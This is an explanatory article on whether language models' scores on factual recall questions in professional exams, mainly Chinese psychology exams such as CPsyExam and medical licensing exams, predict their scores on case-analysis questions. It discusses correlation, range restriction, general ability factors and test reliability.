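# Does factual exam performance predict applied case analysis in language models?

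## Fact questions, case questions and what it means for one score to predict another

Language models are computer programs that generate text by predicting how a passage will continue. Developers and researchers often test them with exams meant for human professionals. Doctors, lawyers and psychological counsellors generally have to pass such an exam before they can practise, so people may take a model's pass as a sign that it could do some of the work.

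Professional exams mix two kinds of question, though. Fact questions ask only for a fact, such as the name of a theorist or the definition of a disorder. Case questions describe a person and ask for a judgment about what is wrong or what to do next. A model might do well on the fact questions and badly on the case questions. Researchers can measure whether that happens, and much of the work so far has been in psychology and medicine.

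*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring procedure. When people use a benchmark score in place of something they want to know but cannot easily measure, the score is a proxy for that thing, which is called the criterion. Here the proxy is the score on fact questions, and the criterion is how well a model handles cases.

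### How professional exams became tests for language models

The practice predates today's chatbots. In August 2017, Xiaoyi, a system developed by the Chinese company iFlytek and Tsinghua University, sat the written part of China's medical licensing exam. Yan reports in *How a robot passed China's medical licensing exam* that it scored 456 out of 600, with a pass mark of 360, after barely reaching 100 in a practice run. Wu Ji of Tsinghua argued that memorising alone could not explain the result, because more than half of the questions since 2013 had concerned patient cases. Guo reports in *Robot passes Chinese national medical exam with flying colors* that iFlytek announced the pass proved an ability in "practical application". The company's chairman, however, told Ma and Cheng (2017), in *Chinese robot becomes world' first machine to pass medical exam*, that the system was "not meant to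 replace doctors".

Two benchmarks made exam questions a standard way to test language models. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (MMLU, 2020) collected multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Its Professional Psychology questions came from practice material for the Examination for Professional Practice in Psychology, the North American licensing exam. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, a collection of about 61,000 questions from medical licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The best system tested on the US questions got 36.7% right, compared with 25% for random guessing.

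Scores then rose quickly. In February 2023, Medical Xpress' *ChatGPT can (almost) pass the US Medical Licensing Exam* (2023) reported a study in which ChatGPT scored at or near the pass mark of roughly 60%. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put GPT-4 in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the US qualifying exam for lawyers, and its predecessor GPT-3.5 in the bottom 10%. A reanalysis by Martinez, summarised in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), placed GPT-4 lower, at the 68th percentile of July test takers. OpenAI's abstract described GPT-4 as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios" in the same sentence that announced the exam results.

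Researchers still often test language models on professional exams. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, looked at the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the preceding five years and found that 60% relied on benchmarks built from medical exams. *KokushiMD-10* (2025) tested 33 models on 50 Japanese licensing exams in ten health professions and counted a model as passing when it reached the official threshold. *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025) applied official pass criteria to 14 Korean professional licences, including those for lawyers, accountants and physicians. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, includes the US part of MedQA, and *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) extends the method to the exam for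 nuclear reactor operators.

Exams are appealing partly for practical reasons. They come with an answer key, a pass mark and thousands of human candidates for comparison, all of which routine clinical work lacks. They are also appealing because society already accepts a pass as evidence that a person is ready to practise, and it is easy to infer the same about a model. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that the exams serve the same purpose for models as for people. The sponsors of the US medical exam made the narrower point that the studies of ChatGPT had left out questions with pictures, heart sounds and computer-based simulations of clinical skills, and so had not covered the whole exam (USMLE, 2023).

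### Recall questions and case questions

A candidate answers a recall question by retrieving a fact, definition or rule. A case question describes a person or situation, and the candidate must identify, explain or decide something about it. The short written description is called the vignette. The Chinese psychology exams used to build the *CPsyExam* benchmark (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) include a clear example of each question type.

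The recall question comes from an exam for middle-school teachers. Candidates must name the educational psychologist who sorted the intellectual goals of teaching into six levels, from knowledge to evaluation. The options are Jerome Bruner, Benjamin Bloom, Robert Gagné and David Ausubel, and the answer is Bloom. The wording contains no clue to the answer, so a candidate who doesn't know this fact can do little except guess.

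The case question comes from an exam for psychological counsellors. A 28-year-old unmarried office worker has spent two months turning over questions he considers pointless, such as whether to use more or less water when washing fruit, or whether to peel a cucumber thickly or thinly. He rewashes his clothes until he feels sure they are clean. He avoids footbridges because he has thoughts of jumping when he is on them, and these thoughts frighten him. He has become irritable and sleeps badly, but he still manages to work. Candidates must pick his core psychological problem from four options: depression (the Chinese term is closer to "low mood"), inner conflict, pessimism and hostility.

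The answer key lists inner conflict as the correct option. Several other options have some support in the vignette, since the man is plainly distressed and loses his temper over small things. The key contains no explanation, but the likely reasoning is that his distress and temper result from thoughts he considers unnecessary but cannot stop. A candidate has to work out which details matter most before any textbook definition becomes useful.

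Case questions still depend on recall. One MedQA vignette describes a 57-year-old man with weakness on his right side, a wasted forearm and abnormal reflexes, and candidates must choose what is most likely associated with the cause. They have to infer from the signs that he has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a degeneration of the nerves that control movement, and then remember that mutations in the SOD1 gene can cause it. A candidate who identifies the disease but doesn't know about SOD1 can still get the question wrong. This is a reason to expect at least some link between recall scores and case scores.

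Medical exams vary in how many of their questions are about cases rather than facts. For the MedQA collection, Jin and colleagues had 100 questions from each of three sources sorted by hand. Case questions made up 98% of the US sample, 31% of the Taiwanese sample and 25% of the mainland Chinese sample. Wu, by contrast, claimed that more than half of the Chinese exam concerned patients. MedQA mixes real exam papers with mock ones, which may explain the difference.

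The simplest way to sort questions is to look for a vignette, but there are others. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) starts from a distinction in cognitive psychology between declarative knowledge (retrieving facts) and procedural knowledge (carrying out steps). It estimates the first from how rare a question's words are and how many named things it contains, and the second from the chain of inferences the question requires. It also cites a finding by the developers of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, that letting models write out their reasoning before answering brought large gains on MMLU-Pro but none on MMLU, where it sometimes lowered scores. The developers concluded that MMLU was "mostly knowledge-driven".

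### From knowing to doing

Both Chinese questions are written questions. Medical educators' standard way of describing how far such questions are from practice is Miller's pyramid, a four-level model that the psychologist George Miller proposed in *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance* (1990). The table pairs each level with the kind of test that teachers commonly use for it, following Essential GP Training Book's *Miller's Pyramid/Prism of Clinical Competence (1990)*, and with an invented task involving the man on the footbridge.

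| Level | What the candidate does | Usual test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows | Recalls facts | Simple true/false or multiple-choice questions | Defines an intrusive thought |
| Knows how | Interprets and applies knowledge on paper | Written cases, essays | Names the man's core problem from the vignette |
| Shows how | Demonstrates a skill in a simulation | Staged clinical exams | Interviews an actor who plays the man |
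| Does | Acts in ordinary practice | Observation at work | Sees the man as a client |

The Bloom question is at the bottom level of the pyramid and the footbridge question is one level up, so comparing recall scores with case scores covers only the first step. A model that answers case questions well has still not been tested on dealing with real people. Similarly, the GPT-4 report gives a score of 77% on the theory questions of the Advanced Sommelier exam, which doesn't show that GPT-4 can taste wine.

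Norcini (2003), in *Work based assessment*, distinguishes the top level most sharply from those below it, because it covers what doctors do in normal practice rather than in artificial tests, including simulations. Norcini also calls it a "sensible but still unproved assumption" that watching doctors at work gives a much better picture of their routine performance than testing them does. The pyramid classifies tests but gives no figure for how well a score at one level predicts a score at the next.

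### How an answer becomes a score

The score on a multiple-choice test is usually the percentage of questions answered correctly. A computer can mark the test, and any two markers will agree. Guessing inflates scores, however. A candidate who knows 60% of the answers and picks at random among four options for the rest will score about 70%. Some exams reduce this effect by using questions with several correct options. If at least two of four options are correct and only the exact set earns the point, there are eleven possible answers, and a random guess succeeds about 9% of the time.

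Question format alone can change scores substantially. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on a larger and harder set of exam questions, with four structural changes that reduced the effect of guessing and of biases towards particular answers. The best model's score fell by 28.4 percentage points on the English version and 31 on the Polish one. Some of that drop presumably reflects the harder material, but it is still a reason not to read a multiple-choice percentage as the share of medicine that a model knows.

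In an open-ended task, the model writes its own answer instead of choosing from options. Somebody then has to judge the answer, often with a rubric, a list of points that the answer should or should not contain. A rubric for the footbridge case might award one point each for noticing that the man resists his own thoughts, asking about the thoughts of jumping and proposing a reasonable next step, and deduct a point for a confident diagnosis of depression. McKinney and colleagues regard human expert review as the gold standard, but experts are slow and do not always agree. The common substitute is a second language model. McKinney and colleagues advise choosing one from a different model family, since models can strongly prefer output from their own family, and having people check a sample of its judgments.

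A rubric score of 75% is not equivalent to a multiple-choice score of 75%. A study that compares multiple-choice recall questions with open-ended case questions changes both content and format, so either could cause a gap between the scores. The Bloom and footbridge questions allow a cleaner comparison because each has four options and one right answer.

### Four claims inside the word "predicts"

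People who say that recall scores predict case scores may have any of these claims in mind:

- A model that gets 90% on recall questions will get about 90% on case questions (equal level).
- The model that does best on recall questions will also do best on case questions, and so on down the list (same ranking).
- A model that passes on recall questions is good enough at case questions (adequacy).
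- Whatever raises a model's recall score will raise its case score too (shared gains).

Evidence for one of these may not support another. Suppose three models take a recall test and two different case tests. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Recall test | Case test 1 | Case test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 55% | 45% |
| B | 80% | 45% | 55% |
| C | 70% | 35% | 35% |

Case test 1 ranks the models in the same order as the recall test, with A first, B second and C third, but every model scores 35 points lower on cases. If the pass mark is 60% on both tests, all three models pass on recall and fail on cases. A buyer can therefore safely use the recall test to pick the best of the three, but would be wrong to conclude from it that any of them is fit for use.

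Most studies report the link as a correlation, written *r*, a number from -1 to 1 that expresses how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. At 1 the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, at 0 there is no straight-line trend, and at -1 one score falls steadily as the other rises. For each model, let *x* be the recall score and *y* the case score, and let *x̄* and *ȳ* be the averages over all the models. Then

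*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²]

The average recall score in the table is 80, so the models' distances from it are +10, 0 and −10 points. On case test 1 the average is 45 and the distances are again +10, 0 and −10. Multiplying each model's two distances and adding the products gives the top of the formula, 100 + 0 + 100 = 200. The bottom is also 200, so *r* = 1. On case test 2 models A and B trade places, so the distances become 0, +10 and −10. The top falls to 100 and the bottom stays at 200, so *r* = 0.5.

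The formula first subtracts the averages, so the 35-point gap does not affect *r*. McKinney and colleagues therefore distinguish correlation from agreement, meaning whether two values coincide on the same scale, and recommend separate statistics for agreement. One of them, the concordance correlation coefficient, also falls when the averages differ. For case test 1 it is about 0.10, while the correlation is 1.

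The formula above is Pearson's correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits the scores. Spearman's correlation uses only their order. If model A had scored 75% on case test 1, the order would be unchanged and Spearman's correlation would stay at 1, while Pearson's would fall to 0.96. Spearman's is the more direct measure for the claim about ranking.

One set of scores can fail to predict both the level and the ranking of another. Alaa and colleagues matched each MedQA question to ten patient records from a large medical centre in which the same drug or diagnosis had come up, and tested seven models on both. MedQA's US questions are nearly all case questions already, so this compares case questions with patient records. Llama 3, an openly available model from Meta, had the second-lowest exam score, 54%, and the highest score on the records, 48%. GPT-4 scored 71% on the exam and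 28% on the records. Alaa and colleagues describe the correlation as modest, but their seven published pairs of scores give an *r* of about −0.06, or about 0.18 without GPT-4, which often gave no answer on the records.

Alaa and colleagues also calculated how often a model was right about a patient when it had answered the matching exam question correctly. GPT-4 was right about 29% of these patients and 28% of all patients, so a correct exam answer barely helped predict whether it would be right about a matching patient. For Llama 3, the figures were 56% and 48%. The study covered only seven models, all now old, and two patients who share a diagnosis may have little else in common, so these results are a poor guide to the size of the gap today.

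The claim about shared gains needs a different kind of evidence. A developer has to give the same model both tests before and after training. Suppose training on psychology textbooks raises model C's recall score from 70% to 80%. Its score on case test 1 could rise from 35% to 45%, matching model B's, but it could also stay at 35% or fall. The table compares different models at one moment, and B may do better than C on both tests for a common reason that extra textbooks don't reproduce, such as being a larger model.

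## A psychology benchmark that scores knowledge and case analysis separately

CPsyExam, the source of the Bloom and footbridge questions, scores each model separately on knowledge and case analysis, using the same question formats for both. Zhao and colleagues released a first version in May 2024 and published a revised one in January 2025 at COLING, a computational linguistics conference. They tested 15 models, including one they had trained, so their data are relevant to level, ranking and shared gains.

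### What the test contains

Zhao and colleagues gathered more than 22,000 questions from websites and books. The questions cover 39 subjects, from experimental psychology to the psychology of tourism, and come from four Chinese exam systems: graduate entrance exams in psychology, qualifying exams for psychological counsellors, qualifying exams for teachers, and self-study exams that adults take in fields such as medicine, engineering and agriculture.

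The Knowledge part contains recall questions. The Case Analysis part contains three types of questions: identification (which method the case calls for or illustrates), reasoning (what underlying problem led to the situation) and application (how a given method would solve the problem). The footbridge question presumably counts as reasoning. In the May 2024 version, Zhao and colleagues called these types "method", "diagnosis" and "treatment". Human exams often make a similar division. For example, the North American licensing exam for psychologists has separate parts for knowledge and skills. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) concludes that knowledge-based formats alone cannot assess a model's psychological abilities in depth.

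Like the MedQA question about SOD1, some of the case questions require knowing a textbook fact. In one, about a 61-year-old retired woman who lives alone, the model must identify which of three principles for telling normal from abnormal psychology her symptom violates.

Each part has questions with one right answer, questions with several right answers, and open questions. One question with several right answers asks what Jung thought personality consists of. To earn the point, a model has to pick consciousness, the personal unconscious and the collective unconscious, but not the fourth option, preconsciousness.

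| Format | Knowledge, training set | Knowledge, test set | Cases, training set | Cases, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer | 6,852 | 2,321 | 44 | 600 |
| Several right answers | 2,230 | 781 | 729 | 200 |
| Open | 2,904 | 100 | 17 | 100 |

Exam questions on public websites may already be in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. To reduce it, Zhao and colleagues took some questions from books in PDF form, drew many from mock exams and shuffled the answer options. They also withheld a second set of questions as large as the test set. They report no scores on it, so it is hard to tell how well these steps worked.

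Subject coverage also complicates the comparison between the two parts. The self-study exams typically contain only knowledge questions, and Zhao and colleagues sampled the four exam systems equally. The Knowledge part therefore covers subjects, such as advertising and tourism, that probably have no counterpart among the cases. A model could lose points on those subjects for reasons unrelated to the difference between recalling facts and analysing a case.

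### GPT-4 and ChatGLM-Turbo change places

Most of the 15 models date from 2023, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Zhao and colleagues gave each model the test twice, once with only the question and once with five worked examples added. The instructions told the model to act as an experienced psychologist and, in the Chinese version, to give only the answer, without analysis. Leaving out the analysis may have lowered case scores more than knowledge scores, since writing out the steps is likely to help more with analysing a vignette than with recalling a name.

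The table shows the percentage of single-answer questions that each model got right. A number such as 6B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

| Model | Knowledge, no examples | Cases, no examples | Knowledge, five examples | Cases, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.56 | 60.33 | 78.63 | 64.17 |
| ChatGLM-Turbo | 63.29 | 69.00 | 73.85 | 65.33 |
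| ChatGPT | 57.43 | 47.33 | 61.53 | 52.67 |
| Zhao and colleagues' own model (6B) | 53.86 | 52.17 | 55.45 | 49.67 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 53.51 | 47.00 | 55.75 | 47.33 |
| ERNIE-Bot | 52.48 | 42.50 | 56.10 | 50.67 |
| MeChat-6B | 50.24 | 48.67 | 51.79 | 44.83 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 49.89 | 52.50 | 53.81 | 48.50 |
| MindChat-7B | 49.25 | 40.83 | 56.92 | 33.83 |
| Yi-6B | 33.26 | 38.83 | 25.39 | 20.00 |
| MindChat-1.8B | 26.50 | 34.17 | 26.50 | 34.17 |
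| Yi-34B | 25.03 | 20.50 | 33.69 | 22.33 |
| Qwen-14B | 24.99 | 20.33 | 38.17 | 30.00 |
| Qwen-7B | 24.99 | 18.83 | 25.68 | 19.67 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 24.99 | 18.67 | 25.12 | 20.67 |

With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 13 points higher than ChatGLM-Turbo, a Chinese model, on knowledge (308 more correct answers) but 9 points lower on cases (52 fewer). Two equally able models would rarely differ by more than 5 or 6 points by chance on a 600-question test, so the gap on cases is unlikely to be luck.

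With five worked examples, however, the case scores are nearly equal. GPT-4 scores 64.17% and ChatGLM-Turbo 65.33%, a difference of seven questions out of 600. GPT-4's lead on knowledge also shrinks, from 13 points to 5. Choosing the better knowledge scorer for case work would therefore lose 9 points on cases without examples and about 1 point with them. This suggests that the reversal depended a lot on how each model responded to a question without examples, and that it is not a fixed difference between the two models.

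The pattern is similar on questions with several right answers. Without examples, ChatGLM-Turbo beat GPT-4 on both knowledge (26.12% to 10.76%) and cases (20.50% to 13.00%). With examples, GPT-4 led by less than 2 points on knowledge, but ChatGLM-Turbo still led by 3 points on cases, or six questions out of 200.

Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4's main weakness was in the reasoning and application question types, but they did not establish why. One possibility is that ChatGLM-Turbo's training included more Chinese counselling material, but they did not test this.

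The open questions don't settle whether knowledge predicts case analysis either, because Zhao and colleagues published only one overall mark per model, not separate marks for knowledge and cases. They used GPT-4 to mark the answers, so GPT-4 has no score. ChatGLM-Turbo came first with 77.79 out of 100, ahead of ERNIE-Bot (73.55) and ChatGPT (72.88). Certified counsellors marked 20 of the questions, chosen at random, and ranked the three models in the same order. The paper reports a correlation of 0.98 between GPT-4's marks and the counsellors', but correlating just the three models' average marks gives the same figure, so it may rest on only three points.

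### Three correlations from one table

Zhao and colleagues do not report a correlation between knowledge and case scores, but their results are enough to calculate one. For single-answer questions without examples, *r* is 0.91 across all 15 models. It falls to 0.69 among the nine models that scored above 35% on knowledge, and to 0.14 among the seven that scored between 49% and 58%.

The main reason for the fall is range restriction, the change in a correlation (usually a fall) that comes from comparing only similar performers. When case scores are plotted against knowledge scores for all 15 models, the best-fitting straight line rises by about 0.87 case points for each knowledge point, and models typically land 6 or 7 points above or below it. Knowledge scores across the whole group span 52 points, so the line rises about 45 points from the lowest knowledge score to the highest, and deviations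 of 6 or 7 points hardly affect the overall order. Among the seven middle models, knowledge scores span only 8 points and the line rises about 7, so deviations of that size can easily change the order.

A standard formula estimates how much of the fall comes from narrowing alone. Let *r* be the correlation in the full group, and let *u* be the spread of knowledge scores in the narrower group divided by their spread in the full group, with spread measured as a standard deviation. If the line and the typical miss stay the same, the correlation in the narrower group should be

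*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

The spread is 2.9 points for the seven middling models and 16.6 for all 15, so *u* is about 0.17 and the expected correlation is 0.36. The table compares the expected correlations with the actual ones. The last column shows the same calculation for the same groups of models with five worked examples in the prompt.

| Models compared | Spread of knowledge scores | Expected *r* | Actual *r*, no examples | Actual *r*, five examples |
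|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 16.6 | – | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Nine above 35% on knowledge | 8.8 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Seven between 49% and 58% | 2.9 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

Narrowing the range accounts for most of the drop in the correlation. The correlation for the seven models, 0.14, is lower than expected, but seven is a very small number. If they were a random sample of similar models, this result would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.8, so it does not show that knowledge and case scores are unrelated among such models. Among these seven, however, small differences in knowledge scores were a poor guide to case scores. ChatGLM2-6B had the second-lowest knowledge score and the highest case score, while ChatGPT had the highest knowledge score and came fourth on cases.

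The 0.91 also has a weakness, because several models' scores probably don't measure their ability. Yi-34B scored 25.03% on knowledge, about the rate for guessing among four options, and three Qwen models of very different sizes all scored exactly 24.99%, or 580 questions out of 2,321. Three models are unlikely to reach the same total by attempting each question. They may have given the same letter every time or failed to answer in the required form. MindChat-1.8B looks similar, since adding worked examples changed neither its knowledge score nor its case score. Its 34.17% on cases is well above the guessing rate, but it might only be the share of case questions for which one particular letter is correct.

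These five models contribute just over half of the numerator of *r*, which is the sum of the products of distances from the averages. A large part of the 0.91 therefore reflects the difference between models that could handle the test and models that could not. That difference is real, but few people need a correlation to see it. The second or third row of the table is more relevant to someone choosing between two usable models.

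### What extra training changed

The results are also relevant to the claim about shared gains. They include a few fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further on a narrower set of examples. In some cases, the table also includes the original model.

MeChat is ChatGLM2-6B fine-tuned on counselling conversations that ChatGPT wrote by expanding single questions and answers into longer exchanges. On single-answer questions without worked examples, MeChat scored almost the same as the original model on knowledge (50.24% against 49.89%) but lower on case analysis (48.67% against 52.50%). Zhao and colleagues suggest that this kind of fine-tuning improved conversation but weakened reasoning and reading comprehension.

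But the evidence that MeChat got worse at cases specifically is weak. The drop is 23 questions out of 600, which could be chance. With five worked examples, the case score is again about 4 points lower, but the knowledge score is also lower, by 2 points. MeChat also did worse on every set of questions with several right answers. Telling ChatGLM2-6B to answer as a psychology student instead of an expert lowered its overall average by 4.5 points, so the prompt alone can cause a change of this size. It is safer to conclude that MeChat lost some ability to answer most kinds of exam questions, and that its knowledge score under one prompt did not show it.

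MindChat-7B's full name indicates that its developers built it from Qwen-7B. In this case, both scores rose, by about 24 points on knowledge and 22 points on cases. But Qwen-7B scored at the guessing rate, so fine-tuning may only have taught the model to answer in a usable form.

Zhao and colleagues' own experiment is more informative because they controlled the training data. They fine-tuned ChatGLM2-6B on the CPsyExam training set in four passes at a very low learning rate, so each step changed the model only slightly.

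| Test questions | Before, no examples | After, no examples | Before, five examples | After, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, one right answer | 49.89 | 53.86 | 53.81 | 55.45 |
| Cases, one right answer | 52.50 | 52.17 | 48.50 | 49.67 |
| Knowledge, several right answers | 9.86 | 21.90 | 14.85 | 19.97 |
| Cases, several right answers | 16.00 | 32.00 | 20.00 | 15.50 |

Without worked examples, the model gained 4 points on single-answer knowledge questions and none on single-answer case questions. Its scores on questions with several right answers doubled for both knowledge and cases.

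The make-up of the training set helps to explain this. It held 6,852 single-answer knowledge questions but only 44 single-answer case questions, so the model had very little practice on the latter, and the knowledge questions did not make up for it. The set also held 729 case questions with several right answers, and on questions of that kind the model's score rose from 32 out of 200 to 64. It seems more likely that the model learned to handle the format, for instance that it should choose more than one letter, than that it got better at case analysis, which should have raised its score on single-answer cases too. The results with five worked examples fit this explanation, since the examples also demonstrate the format. With them, the untrained model did better on both knowledge and case questions with several right answers, and the trained model's advantage on the case questions disappeared.

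An earlier attempt helped even less. In the May 2024 version, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a different model, ChatGLM3-6B. Without worked examples, its knowledge and case scores on single-answer questions both fell by about half a point. On questions with several right answers, the same training raised its knowledge score from 5.63% to 10.50% but lowered its case score from 17.00% to 5.50%.

### Newer models on the same questions

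Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested 13 later models on the CPsyExam test set in *Psyche-R1*, and none scored at the guessing rate. Knowledge scores on single-answer questions without worked examples ranged from 57.56% to 87.49%. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had the highest knowledge score and also the highest case score, 76.83%.

Knowledge and case analysis scores correlate at 0.95 across all 13 models. The correlation falls to 0.76 among the 11 that scored above 76% on knowledge, and to 0.50 among the 9 between 76% and 83%. Restricting the range again weakens the correlation, but the link is stronger than in the older results and can't be an artefact of models that failed to take the test.

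The gap between knowledge and case scores is wider in the newer results. In the older ones, four of the 15 models scored higher on cases than on knowledge. In the newer ones, all 13 models scored lower on cases, by 6 to 15 points and by 11 on average, so using the knowledge score as an estimate would have overestimated every model's case score.

Some pairs of models still rank in one order on knowledge and the opposite order on cases. GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, scored 80.70% on knowledge and 66.33% on cases. EmoLLM, a much smaller model fine-tuned for psychology, scored 78.41% and 72.50%. Unlike the earlier reversal, this one remains when the models are given five worked examples, with EmoLLM leading by 5.5 points on cases and trailing by about 2 on knowledge.

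Dai and colleagues also tested the same 13 models and five others on a second benchmark, which draws on China's national counsellor exam and scores theory, professional ethics and case analysis separately. On single-answer questions, the correlation between theory and case scores is only 0.50 for the 13 models and 0.53 for all 18. Range restriction can't explain the difference from 0.95, because the 13 theory scores span 37 points, a wider range than the knowledge scores on CPsyExam. Excluding the largest outlier, PsyDT, which scored 80.70% on theory and 35.56% on cases, raises the correlation only to 0.64.

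Larger versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored higher on factual knowledge in both exams, but higher on case analysis in only one. On CPsyExam, the knowledge score rose from 77% for the model with 7 billion parameters to 81% for the one with 14 billion and 85% for the one with 72 billion, and the case score rose from 69% to 72% and then 74%. On the counsellor exam, the theory score rose from 78% to 80% and then 83%, but the case score was 47% for all three models.

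The case score also depends on how answers are marked. The counsellor benchmark includes 100 open case questions, which Dai and colleagues scored by counting how many words and phrases an answer shared with a reference answer. Of all 18 models, DeepSeek-R1 scored best on single-answer cases but had the lowest single-word overlap on the open questions. Dai and colleagues interpret this as a weakness in open-ended work, but the measure could equally be at fault, since a good analysis in different words would score badly.

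Their main purpose was to train their own model, Psyche-R1, from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The training data included about 8,000 questions from the CPsyExam training set. On the CPsyExam test, Psyche-R1 scored 6 points higher than the original model on knowledge and 2 points higher on cases. With five worked examples, it gained more on cases (7.5 points) than on knowledge (5 points).

They also tested different training mixtures on the counsellor exam, and this comparison is more revealing. One ingredient was about 75,000 psychology questions with written-out reasoning, drawn largely from textbooks and question banks. Another was about 73,000 exchanges in which someone describes a problem and receives an empathetic reply. The table gives single-answer scores.

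| Added training data | Theory | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.46 | 47.57 |
| Empathetic exchanges | 65.84 | 35.77 |
| Psychology questions | 80.47 | 37.94 |
| Both | 86.13 | 61.71 |
| Both, plus public datasets | 87.70 | 63.31 |

Training on the psychology questions alone raised the theory score by 2 points and lowered the case score by almost 10. A developer who watched only the theory score would have thought the training had worked. The textbook questions were more than recall drills, because the instructions for generating them specified questions that require reasoning.

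It is less clear that the psychology questions did lasting harm to case analysis. On questions with several right answers, the same training raised the case score by 4 points and lowered the theory score by 5. Each ingredient used alone lowered the single-answer case score by about 10 points or more, but the two together raised it by 14, which is odd. Dai and colleagues report one result for each mixture, so some of these changes may come from chance differences between training runs.

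## What raises or lowers the measured correlation

Besides range restriction, several other features of a study can raise or lower *r* even if the real link between knowing facts and handling cases stays the same.

### Overall ability

A large, recent model tends to beat a small, old one at nearly everything, so its recall and case scores will usually both be higher, even if knowing facts contributes nothing to analysing a case. Researchers call the component that scores on different tests share a general factor, a term from human intelligence testing.

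If two tests have only overall ability in common, the correlation between them is the product of each test's correlation with overall ability. Two tests that each correlate at 0.95 with overall ability should therefore correlate with each other at 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90.

A partial correlation measures how much of a link remains when a third variable is held constant. With *x* for the recall score, *y* for the case score and *g* for overall ability, the formula is

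*r*(*xy*, holding *g* constant) = (*r*<sub>xy</sub> − *r*<sub>xg</sub> × *r*<sub>yg</sub>) / √[(1 − *r*<sub>xg</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>yg</sub>²)]

If recall and case scores correlate at 0.90 and each correlates at 0.95 with overall ability, their partial correlation controlling for overall ability is (0.90 − 0.9025) / 0.0975 ≈ −0.03, or about zero. Among models of equal overall ability, the recall score would not help predict the case score.

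However, the partial correlation depends heavily on the two values of 0.95. If both were 0.85, it would be 0.64. A correlation of 0.95 measured across 15 models could not rule out a true value of 0.85, so distinguishing the two takes many models.

There is good evidence for a general factor in models' benchmark scores. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a public leaderboard from July 2026 with 12 benchmarks, four of which approximate paid work or tasks that require using software tools. Ninety-six model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) had scores on all 12. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and a single component accounted for 79% of the variation in scores. The work benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other.

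Zhu also predicted each work benchmark from a simple average of the other 11 benchmarks. This explained 77% of the variation, but the typical error was about half a standard deviation, which is enough to reorder models with similar scores. The 11 included the other work benchmarks, so academic tests alone might predict less accurately.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found a general factor across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) attributes 90% of the variation to one component, though with only 19 models and five benchmarks. Even within creative tasks, *AGC-Bench* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variation among 83 models.

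It is less clear what the factor represents. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that it is largely a stand-in for model size. According to Zhu's summary of that paper, removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Developers mostly don't publish the sizes of their newest models, so Zhu used release date instead. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. Adjusting for it cut the factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty interval for that drop includes zero.

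Adjusting for model size or release date may remove too much of the correlation, since newer and larger models may handle cases better partly because they know more. Still, the adjusted correlation is more useful to someone choosing between two models of similar size released in the same month. None of these studies separates recall questions from case questions, so they don't show how large the adjusted correlation is.

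### Chance error in the scores

Every score contains some luck. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between models, from 0 (all luck) to 1 (none). Luck on one test is usually unrelated to luck on another, so it weakens the correlation between them:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of *x* × reliability of *y*)

If the true correlation is 0.9 and the two tests have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.9 × √0.45, or about 0.60. A test that is too short to be reliable can therefore make knowledge and case analysis look only moderately related when they are strongly related.

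A short test tends to lower the measured correlation because chance error makes its scores less reliable. If a model gets a proportion *p* of *n* questions right, the chance error in its score is about √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]. At 50% correct, that is 5 percentage points on a 100-question test and 1.7 points on a 900-question test. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the reliability is 25/(25 + 25) = 0.5 for the short test and 25/(25 + 2.8) = 0.9 for the long one. Case tests are often shorter than factual tests, as in CPsyExam.

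Reliability also depends on which models are compared. If their true scores had a standard deviation of only 2 points, the reliability of the 900-question test would fall from 0.9 to about 0.6.

A model's score can vary by chance with the order of the answer options, as well as with the choice of questions. *Medmarks* ran most of its multiple-choice tests three times and shuffled the answer options in two of the runs. On a set of 100 questions designed to catch inflexible clinical reasoning, the highest and lowest scores of xAI's Grok 4 were 11 points apart. When the options stayed in the same order, the gap was 2 points.

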